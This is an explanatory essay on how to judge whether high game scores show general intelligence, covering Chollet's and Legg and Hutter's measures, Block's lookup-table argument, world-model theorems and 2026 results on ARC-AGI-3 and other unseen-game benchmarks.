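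Suppose there is only one task, ω · θ is 1, and each learner has a single possible course of training. Sol is 1,000 bits long. Given TrainSol and the untrained learner, writing Sol takes another 500 bits, so GD is 0.5. Built-in knowledge supplies 200 bits, so P is 0.2. A fast learner reaches θ after receiving 100 bits of relevant new information, so its E is 0.1 and its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 1.67. A slow learner needs 800 bits, so its E is 0.8 and its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. Both learners reach the same skill, but the fast learner's score is more than three times as high.

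If the task is instead the ball game and training includes all million situations, the shortest program that catches every ball in training moves the paddle to the ball's column and stops it there. The same program catches every ball in the test, so nothing is missing and GD is 0. The task adds 0/(P + E) = 0 to the learner's score, however little practice the learner needed.

A person who had practised every situation would also get zero for this task, and so would a learner that could master any other game in ten minutes. The zero means that the test contained nothing new to generalize to. Neither the zero nor step 5 shows that the learner is unintelligent. A top score at a thoroughly practised game doesn't show whether the learner is intelligent.

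The formula penalizes practice less than one might expect. A learner that stores all its data can't receive the same information twice, so its experience, E, can't exceed what was missing at the start. Apart from small corrections, P + E is therefore at most 1. A billion further games don't lower the score of a lookup table that keeps everything. Only a learner that forgets, or that needs to see things several times, can accumulate more experience. Chollet's hashtable gets no credit because dense sampling reduces the difficulty to zero, not because it has practised so much.

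### Objections to the formula

GD can be 0 even without dense sampling. If a learner watches only 20 rounds of the ball game, with balls on both sides of the paddle, the shortest program that fits those rounds may well be "move towards the ball". That program also works in every other situation, so GD would again be 0. Yet most people would say that a learner that found this rule in 20 rounds had generalized.

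Chollet anticipates that his definition will look odd here, since people usually expect the simplest explanation to generalize best. He replies that the simplest rule for the past throws away information that could be useful later. In his example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if the number is above zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A program that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. The example is a strange choice because Chollet usually uses this method, called nearest neighbour, to illustrate weak generalization. It also shows only that simple rules sometimes fail. Scientists often find simple rules that hold far beyond the original data, and a measure that excludes this ability leaves out much of what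 people mean by intelligence.

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that Chollet's measure of difficulty depends on the programming language. The measure is a ratio of shortest program lengths. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed amount, which theorists usually ignore, but that amount can be enormous. In Gurevich's example, the lengths in one language are 1 and 100, so the difficulty is 1/100. In a language where both are a million longer, the difficulty of the same task is 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1. Choosing a language in advance would solve this problem, but no algorithm can compute the shortest lengths, or even approximate them to within a fixed error.

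Gurevich adds that Chollet proves no theorems with this mathematics, and that his approach doesn't really depend on it. This seems right, because one can judge without measuring anything in bits that a player who needed ten minutes learned more efficiently than one who needed ten thousand years. Chollet says he means his definition of intelligence to be useful, not the one true definition.

Researchers also disagree about whether learning efficiency is intelligence at all. When Gurevich presented Chollet's definition to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, Valiant asked which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Joseph Chen points out that children learn better than adults in many ways, so on this definition people would get less intelligent as they grow up. He also notes that one student may learn the first 90 per cent of a subject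 faster while another learns the rest faster. Chollet's definition partly addresses the case of the two students because it compares learners only at a fixed level of skill, but the ranking then depends on which level the evaluator picks.

The case of children is harder for Chollet, because adults know more, which makes P larger and lowers their scores further. He could say that adults have more skill, not more intelligence, but then the disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined the field in 1968 as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Someone who uses "intelligence" for the ability to do such tasks will take a high score as direct evidence of it. Step 5 is about intelligence in Chollet's sense, the ability to deal with what one has not prepared for.

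### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that rewards performance itself, provided that it is broad enough. They had collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the average total reward that the agent collects in μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, so simple environments get more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

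Priors and experience do not appear in this formula. An agent that starts with full knowledge of an environment scores at least as well as one that has to work everything out. Learning slowly lowers the score because the agent misses rewards in the meantime, but the formula does not penalize any amount of training beforehand.

The ball-game table also does badly on this measure, but for a different reason. It collects the full reward in one environment and very little in most others. A top score at one game is therefore little evidence of intelligence by either Legg and Hutter's measure or Chollet's. But a system that does well nearly everywhere after enormous training would be highly intelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure, however it acquired its abilities, while its intelligence by Chollet's would depend on how much of what it can do was new to the system and its developers.

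Chollet rejects the idea of a single scale for all possible minds. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all optimization methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. People, too, are good at only a narrow range of problems. They are quite good at finding short routes between points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He therefore wants to compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people. The theorem is not an objection to Legg and Hutter's formula, because the formula gives problems unequal weights. But Gurevich's point about programming languages does apply to the formula, since in a language with a very short command for chess, chess would count for more than almost everything else.

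A lookup table could, in principle, get a near-perfect score even here. The weights add up to at most 1, so a finite number of environments carries nearly all of the total weight. In each of these, an agent can expect nearly all of its reward within a finite time. A table listing the best action for every history over that time would therefore score almost as high as any agent could. Success across many environments alone doesn't rule out lookup, and a philosopher had already made the same argument about conversation.

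### Block's table of conversations

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner, and a machine passes if the judge can't distinguish it from a person. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacked a definition of intelligence based on this test, according to which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the judge types. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His argument runs as follows:

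1. A judge can type only a limited amount in an hour, so there is a finite number of possible one-hour conversations.
2. Programmers could in principle list all of those in which one side's replies are sensible throughout.
3. A machine could store this list. After each message, it would find a stored conversation that begins in the same way and type the next line.
4. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, so it would have the capacity that the definition describes.
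5. But it would only be looking up lines that the programmers had thought of, so it would be no more intelligent than a toaster.
6. The capacity is therefore not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

Block calls the view in the last step *psychologism*. His table is much like Chollet's, except that each row is an entire conversation up to that point, and the rows come from people's knowledge instead of practice. In Chollet's terms, the programmers supply the skill through priors.

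Most objections to Block target one of his premises. One objection to the fifth is that it proves too much, because people could credit any program's intelligence to its programmers. Block answers that a machine could work out replies its programmers had never considered, and those would be its own. This is close to Chollet's developer-aware generalization. An objection to the fourth premise is that a list written last year contains no sensible answer to a question about this morning's news. Block answers that the programmers could imitate an intelligent castaway who had heard no news for years. One could also insist that the machine is intelligent, since it does everything a thinking partner would do. Few people find this attractive once they know how the machine works, though their reaction is an intuition rather than a further argument.

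The most common reply is that the machine could never exist. Block accepted this but said it didn't matter, because a definition fails if there is even one possible counterexample. The same defence doesn't work for Chollet's step 5, because that step is a claim about evidence, which depends on what real systems are likely to be. If no real system could be a table, the logical possibility of a table is no reason to doubt a real system that scores well.

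### Whether the table's size matters

Block's table would be too large to build. If the judge can choose among only ten sensible messages at each turn, a conversation with 80 turns can go in 10⁸⁰ ways, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chess and Go also have too many positions for a complete table.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defends the Turing test, although in a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he calls Block's argument the best one against behavioural tests. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) he tries to reconcile the philosophers' objections with the strong feeling that a machine that passed would deserve some credit. He proposes settling for statistical proof instead of logical proof, given weak assumptions about what can physically exist. His *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014)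 uses limits such as the age of the universe to calculate how long a test a memorizing machine could pass. A longer test would rule out pure memorization in any universe like ours. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made the related point that a table of memorized replies gets exponentially larger as conversations get longer, so the interesting question is whether a program of reasonable size could do the same job.

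If no table can be large enough, a system that replies equally well must produce its replies from something much smaller, which means it has *compressed* the task. Even a few random trials can be strong evidence of this. A table with replies for half of all conversations would get through 20 randomly chosen conversations only about once in a million attempts, and any table that physics allows would cover far less than half.

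Compression makes skill in large games more meaningful than step 5 suggests. KataGo plays well in positions that nobody has stored, so it can't be a table of positions. But this argument only works if the test samples the whole range of situations, and most tests don't. The Brute outscored DQN on Asterix by storing paths through a game that always began the same way. Human judges also tend to ask similar questions, so a chatbot with a modest list of prepared answers could get through many conversations. Twenty successes with ordinary judges are therefore much weaker evidence than twenty with random conversations.

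Compressing a large table into a short procedure can still produce a very narrow skill. A table of products for every pair of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries. A pocket calculator replaces it with a short procedure and never makes a mistake, while people are poor at multiplying such numbers, but this does not show that the calculator could learn to drive. Similarly, the rule "move towards the ball" replaces a million rows but is useless in chess.

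A system may also compress its training situations into a shortcut that fails elsewhere. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin when it was moved, the Pong players relied on the opponent's paddle, and KataGo misjudged large rings of stones. Each skill covered too many situations to be stored in a lookup table, but it still depended on something the training situations had in common.

What a system reads from each situation can matter more than whether it uses a table. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, a preprint by He and Wu (2027), compares two learners that receive a string of symbols and repeat it backwards. One stores each symbol under its position in the string. If it has practised only with strings of up to 40 symbols, it has no information about position 41. The other moves a counter up by one for every symbol it receives and down by one for every symbol it outputs. It reads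 only the symbol it received when the counter last had its current value, not the number on the counter. Its rule has only eight situations, all of which occur in strings of two symbols.

He and Wu prove that a position-reading learner always has a "twin" that acts identically on everything in training but differently on some longer string, so their training scores are always the same. A learner that reads only whether things match can have a small, finite rule table that works at every length its memory allows. In their experiments, such a system practised on strings of up to five symbols, received a larger memory, and then reversed a string of a million symbols without error. The researchers designed the memory and the system learned only how to use it, so on a developer-aware measure they get much of the credit. Still, its finite table generalizes very far at one kind of task, so "a table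 could do it" is not always a reason to dismiss a skill.

The compression reply therefore shows that skill is evidence of a compact method if the test is varied enough. Even then, evidence of generality has to come from success at many different tasks rather than skill at one.

### What competence at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to reach many different goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Anyone who can query the agent can work out this model from its choices alone. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability of each next situation, given the present situation and action. The term has other meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, and some people use it for programs that generate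 video.

The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many situations and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any situation to any other.
- The agent sees the whole situation and never acts at random.
- The agent receives a goal as an input. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach A, then B, then C", or alternatives, such as "do this sequence or that one". The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.
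- For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ (delta) times as often as the best possible agent.

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often the "left" button sticks in a particular situation in a version of the ball game. The agent first presses either "left" or "right", then returns to that situation 100 times and presses "left" each time. If its first press was "left", it succeeds if the button sticks at most k of those 100 times, and if its first press was "right", it succeeds if the button sticks more than k times. The first press therefore shows which outcome the agent treats as more likely.

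If the button sticks 30 per cent of the time, a perfect agent bets on "more than k" when k is 10 and on "at most k" when k is 50, switching when k is close to 30. The researcher divides the value of k at the switch by 100 to get the probability, without looking inside the agent. The same method works for every other situation and action.

An imperfect agent may change its bet in the wrong place, but not by much. For a true probability p, the error of the estimate is at most

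√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0075 for goals of depth 10,001. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned accurate probabilities for all but rare events, even if it fails fairly often. If p is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event.

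Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The estimated probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach goals of greater depth n.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to environments the agent sees only in part. He also shows that the agent needs to be competent only at goals with two alternatives, a much smaller set. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, obtain a similar result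 for partly hidden environments that the researcher can reset.

None of this applies to a high score at a single game. The table for the ball game takes no goal as an input, so a researcher can't offer it choices. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next situation can reach them perfectly without having learned any of the probabilities. This is consistent with the earlier result that a player can have a nearly perfect policy with only a rough record of how the game works.

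The theorem doesn't settle Block's question either, because it holds for agents of any design. An enormous table with the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the assumptions, and a researcher could extract a world model from it as well. The model would be in the table only in the sense that the entries determine it. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The theorem adds to the compression reply by describing what the compressed knowledge contains. There are too many depth-n goals for any real agent to store an answer for each, so an agent that is good at them must hold its knowledge in a more compact form, and that knowledge must include how its environment behaves.

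For step 5, this means that a good score across many multi-step goals is evidence of much more than a good score at one, but it is still evidence about a single environment. Richens and colleagues distinguish between handling new goals and adapting to a changed environment, and show that adapting takes strictly more knowledge. If two features of a situation always change together, an agent may not be able to tell from the probabilities which one causes the other, and it can reach every goal without knowing. It needs to know once the features stop changing together. A Pong player with a perfect model of the ordinary game could reach any goal in it, but that model need not include what happens when the opponent's paddle stops following the ball.

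## How systems do in games they have never seen

A high score is better evidence of general ability when it follows less practice, so the natural test is a game that neither the player nor its developers have seen. The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. At its release, no AI model scored above 0.50 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning from move to move.

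### Puzzle games without instructions

Game developers made the 135 small games of ARC-AGI-3 by hand. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning.

Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe an early version of one game, ls20, in which each of the first three levels gives the player something new to learn. On the first level, the player has to find an object that changes the shape of a key, because the exit opens only for the right shape. The second level adds energy supplies, which the player needs to avoid running out of moves. On the third, the key's colour matters too.

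The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. They draw on ideas that people acquire very early, for example that objects persist and can block each other. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. This is what the Foundation means when it says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. The typical attempt took about seven minutes.

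Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are *semi-private*, which means the Foundation uses them to test companies' models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. It guards the remaining 55 more closely and uses them for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

### A score that counts moves

For each level, the Foundation takes the people who finished it and uses the middle person's number of moves, h, as the human baseline. A program that finishes the level in a moves scores

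(h / a)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves and a program takes 100, it scores 0.1², or 1 per cent. A program that takes twice as many moves as people scores 25 per cent. Only moves in the game count, so computing time between moves does not affect the score.

In official runs, the Foundation stops a program that has made five times as many moves as the baseline. The program in this example would have to stop after 50 moves and get nothing for the level. The lowest possible score for a finished level is 4 per cent.

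Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, and a player who finishes only the first three at the human pace scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. A program that is faster than the baseline on a level earns a small bonus for it, but no game can contribute more than 100 per cent.

An average person would score well below full marks. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), using the official records, that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. Many testers did not finish every level, and the squaring in the scoring formula means any detour lowers the score sharply.

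### Lookup before and during the test

The games involve no chance, so the same moves always have the same result. The Foundation has published a program that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. Like the Brute on Atari, it could not play a game that began differently. The official leaderboard therefore never includes scores on the public games.

Developers can also build knowledge of the public games into the *harness*, the software that passes screens to a model and moves back to the game. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three games, then tried the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without the harness. A strategy developed for some games can therefore help a lot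 in similar games but not at all in others.

Private games defeat a stored recording, but a program can still fill a table during the test. In December 2025, Rudakov and colleagues published a solver that does this without any training:

1. It divides the screen into patches of a single colour and hides what looks like a status bar.
2. It computes an address from the remaining picture. Two screens count as the same situation only if these pictures match exactly.
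3. It keeps a map of every situation it has visited and where each move from there led.
4. It tries moves it has not yet tested in the current situation, starting with clicks on patches that look like buttons.
5. When it has tested all the promising moves there, it takes the shortest known route to a situation where some remain.

The solver works much like Go-Explore, except that it cannot restore a saved situation and has to return to it by playing. Dividing the screen into patches matters because a player can click on any of 4,096 cells, and most of those clicks do the same thing.

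Rudakov and colleagues tested the solver on six games from a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, with 52 levels in all. With at most 4,000 moves per game, the solver finished 19 levels, and a player that moved at random finished 9. On the three games that were private at the time, a program built around the language model GPT-4.1 finished 5 levels and the random player 6. In runs of eight hours, the solver finished a median of 30 levels. It came third in the official contest despite a programming error that made it restart the same level over and over. Because of the error, it finished only 12 of the private levels, compared with a median of 16 in later runs.

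A program with no ability to generalize finished more than half the levels of games it had never seen. Withholding practice before the test isn't enough to measure generalization, because a player with unlimited moves can practise during the test. The preview contest favoured this kind of search because it ranked programs by levels finished and used the number of moves only to break ties.

The 2026 scoring penalises extra moves. The solver needed a median of about 69,000 moves on the sixth level of a game called vc33, while *ARC-AGI-3* gives a figure of about 50 for that level. If the level is the same in both versions, the solver would score 0.00005 per cent on it, and an official run would have ended after 250 moves. The solver would do better on the game's first level, where it needed 9 moves and people need fewer than 5, but that level has the lowest weight.

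Squaring the ratio does not remove lookup entirely. A search can still earn points on levels with very few situations. A table filled before the test would earn full marks if it happened to contain the right games, because counting moves penalizes only practice done during the test.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months

The best model at the March release was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games by two models that had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, to find out why they did so poorly.

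Most commonly, a model learned what a control did but never worked out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one control turned a container and another poured paint, but it did not work out that it should aim the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game with the key, as a version of Breakout. A nearest-neighbour table does something similar when it returns the closest stored example even though that example is very different from the input.

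Even winning a level could mislead a system about how to play the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to finish despite this mistake. The next level required pushing objects, but the model kept clicking on targets. The CoinRun agent's training levels had misled it in the same way.

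At the March launch, Chollet explained the low scores much as he had in 2019. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that the models relied on memorization and retrieval and could not handle a game unlike any they had seen. Scores rose sharply within six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent by July, and the Foundation measured 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 the same month. Astra followed in September.

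### What the model may remember

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model with two harnesses. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so what it can remember of its game depends largely on what the harness sends back to it.

The *Standard harness* is the same for every company's model. It carries forward the notes in the model's visible replies, but not its hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's July description of the official harness, it also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for only about 40 screens at one character per cell. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses memory features that the model's developer supplies. For Astra, it keeps the hidden reasoning from move to move and replaces a long history with a summary, which OpenAI calls *compaction*.

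*Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. The scores are for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every effort setting when its memory was intact, but its score depended heavily on effort when it wasn't. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into the visible reply, which this harness keeps.

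TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It points out that the 99.9 per cent many reports give for Astra came from a different harness than Sol's 7.8. Memory alone does not explain the difference between the models. When OpenAI gave Sol the same two features, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, still far below Astra's score on the harder private games.

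It is less clear which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. The Foundation thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, and only a common interface allows a fair ranking of different companies' models. But people in the Foundation's testing centre could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions they played under. OpenAI also uses both features in its ordinary products, and neither contains any strategy for puzzle games, whereas the harness from Duke does.

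### Fewer moves than people

With maximum effort and the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and on average it used 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level. The ARC Prize Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now writes that this holds only for brute-force methods. Once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

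The people in this comparison were members of the public on their first attempt, and the baseline is the middle finisher rather than the best. The count also leaves out thinking, which is where Astra's effort went. Astra needed less experience of the games than these people did, but its run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while the Foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried.

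*ARC-AGI-3* defined success as matching human efficiency, on average, in private games the system has never seen. Astra matched average human efficiency in the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter, but not with the Standard harness. The Foundation accepts that Astra can figure out how an unfamiliar game works and reach its goals without instructions, and calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization.

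The Foundation does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Every game in the test is deterministic and has a fixed goal, unlike most of what people do. Chollet had already made a similar point in March, when no model had reached 1 per cent. He said that even a near-perfect score would not mean a model was at human level, because the games take minutes to learn and need far simpler models of cause and effect than people have of the world.

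### Whether practice on similar games explains the score

In the same interview, Chollet said that one condition for solving ARC-AGI-3 "the right way" was not training on millions of games. ARC Prize's account of the result gives no information about Astra's training data, so it is unknown whether Astra met this condition.

A company could produce the games. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes a game from a short prompt. Learning programs can then practise the game at more than a million decisions per second on a single powerful computer. A puzzle game also has an exact reward, because the program can check whether the player has finished the level. *ARC-AGI-3* describes training on artificial lookalikes as a form of overfitting, which the Foundation tries to discount on its leaderboard. But the Foundation accesses the models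 through their developers' servers and cannot inspect how they were trained.

A high score on the private games could not come from a recording of the public games or from a dense sampling of small variations on them. It could still come from a leak, since the Foundation has sent the semi-private games to several companies' servers while testing their models. A high score on the 55 fully private games would largely remove this doubt.

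The private games are unlike the 25 public ones, but they may resemble some of the games in a collection of millions, so the private set does not rule out sampling on a larger scale. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Schema* that models whose training data end before the games' public release have scored at most 30 per cent in the basic harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent. If its training data extend past that release, exposure to the public games or to writing about them may have helped. But newer models also tend to be better at everything else, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

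Astra's notes show more directly what happened during play. Astra invented a compact notation for each game. In s5i5, for instance, it recorded the lengths of the coloured mechanisms and the order in which to extend or shorten them. In another harness, it could write and run programs. For a maze game called tu93, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and later for moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen.

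A plain lookup table does not do this. The notes suggest that Astra worked out the rules of each game as it played, and so does the large benefit of keeping its reasoning. Neither is conclusive. A player who already knew the rules would also do worse if it forgot its plan halfway through. And since the Foundation keeps the private games secret, the published examples presumably come from public ones, which Astra may have encountered in training.

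The notes also don't show how Astra acquired its ability to learn. AdA learned to experiment by practicing on generated tasks, and a model trained on a million puzzle games might similarly learn to take excellent notes on them.

DiG-bench, which other researchers published in August 2026, tests systems on a different kind of game, with short strings of letters, numbers and symbols instead of pictures. The player might have to query whether various strings satisfy a hidden rule, then classify new ones, losing a life for each mistake. Its makers reported that the strongest model they tested won 71.4 per cent of the games. Zeng and colleagues ran Astra on the 21 public games with a basic harness, and it won 19 at maximum effort and 11 at medium effort. If Astra succeeded in ARC-AGI-3 because it had practised on coloured grids, it had learned something that also worked without them. However,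 21 games is a small sample, and like those in ARC-AGI-3, they are small, deterministic puzzles with hidden rules.

Models older than Astra can also do well with more help. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next screen. Schema checks the program against every move so far, and the model can use the program to search for a plan without using real moves. When a prediction fails, Schema stops the plan and shows the model the unexpected screen. The table shows scores on the 25 public games. The coding harness let models write programs and keep files but did not require this procedure.

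| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

In the basic harness, the same models scored between 1.2 and 20.2 per cent. Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema and had Opus 4.8 play the ten longest games. The score fell from 72.9 to 58.8 per cent when the model wrote its theory in prose, and to 52.4 per cent when the harness no longer stopped plans after a failed prediction. In one game without this safeguard, the model made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

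Stronger models seem to need less of this. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, Rodionov (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish every public level with a theory written in ordinary text, using 41 per cent fewer moves than people. He warns that the model is newer than the games and that he did not test it on private ones, so his result shows only that the public set has become too easy.

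These experiments make it unlikely that Astra's score depends on a trick specific to its training. Several models from two companies can discover the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games if they have a good way of keeping and testing what they learn. But both companies could have trained their models on generated games, and the older models' best results are on public games. There is strong evidence that Astra learns during play, but only weak evidence about how much a game could differ from its training before Astra stopped learning. OpenAI could greatly reduce this uncertainty by disclosing whether it trained Astra on generated puzzle games and, if so, on how many kinds.

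### Games that people play for fun

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of mechanics than ARC-AGI-3. In February 2026, about six months before Astra, the researchers took 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, a shop for computer games, and had a language model write simplified versions. People then played these and asked for corrections. Each game took about half an hour to produce, and the researchers keep 90 per cent of the games private.

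The 106 human players each tried ten games, for two minutes per game. The seven models also got two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their moves. They received a description of the game, recent screenshots and their own notes, so this test was easier than ARC-AGI-3 in one respect. The designs were also less novel, since they came from popular games that people had written about at length.

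The best model reached 8.5 per cent of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean, which gives great weight to failures. Ying and colleagues set the human median to 100 in each game and counted any score below 1 as 1. A model that scored 20 in two-thirds of the games and failed completely in the rest would have a geometric mean of about 7, compared with an arithmetic mean of about 14. The actual models performed similarly. They made some progress in roughly two-thirds of the games, mostly reaching 10 to 30 per cent of the human level, and made almost no progress in the others.

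The models also took between 12 and 20 times as long as people, and many spent at least 20 minutes on two minutes of play. They did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games as in other games, so slow reactions were not the main reason for their low scores. They had most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out hidden rules.

The strongest models in this test were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Models of roughly that generation scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 a month later, so the results are weak evidence of how Astra would perform. They still provide a baseline for measuring whether the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 carries over to games with different mechanics.

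Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues were more pessimistic about how AI handles new games in a paper from early 2026. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that when a language model is given a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* (2026) dates an interview with Togelius about the paper to March, so they wrote it at least five months before Astra.

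The researchers doubted each kind of system for a different reason. According to NYU Tandon's summary, *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, reinforcement learning produces players that fail after small changes to a game. Planning programs need a fast and accurate simulator, which few modern games provide. Language models have learned mainly from text rather than from sequences of situations and actions, and their successes in well-known games often depend on software written for that game. The researchers consider programming an exception that supports their case, because it resembles a game with clear rules and quick feedback, and the models have practised it extensively.

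Astra's result refutes the prediction of almost certain failure, at least for small turn-based puzzles. There was also some evidence against it in July. OpenAI cites a recording in which GPT-5.6 Sol completes a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. That was a single success in a sequel to a well-known game, and the training data may have covered much of what Sol needed.

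Togelius and colleagues set a much harder challenge than ARC-AGI-3. A system would have to learn any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or the App Store, without earlier training on that game, in about as much playing time as a person needs. NYU Tandon puts this at perhaps tens of hours for a skilled player. The researchers wrote that nobody was seriously attempting the challenge. Many of these games run in real time, and some have no single definition of winning and therefore no defined reward.

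Real-time play was still an obstacle after Astra's release. The paper *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (November 2026) reports that adapting a program to a new real-time game usually takes human work specific to that game, such as writing a controller or designing rewards. It cites a finding that leading reasoning models score much lower in fast three-dimensional games if play continues while the models think. Each attempt also takes real playing time, so a learner gets few attempts. ARC-AGI-3 waits for each move and AI GameStore pauses every second, so neither test measures how well a system learns when the game keeps running while it thinks.
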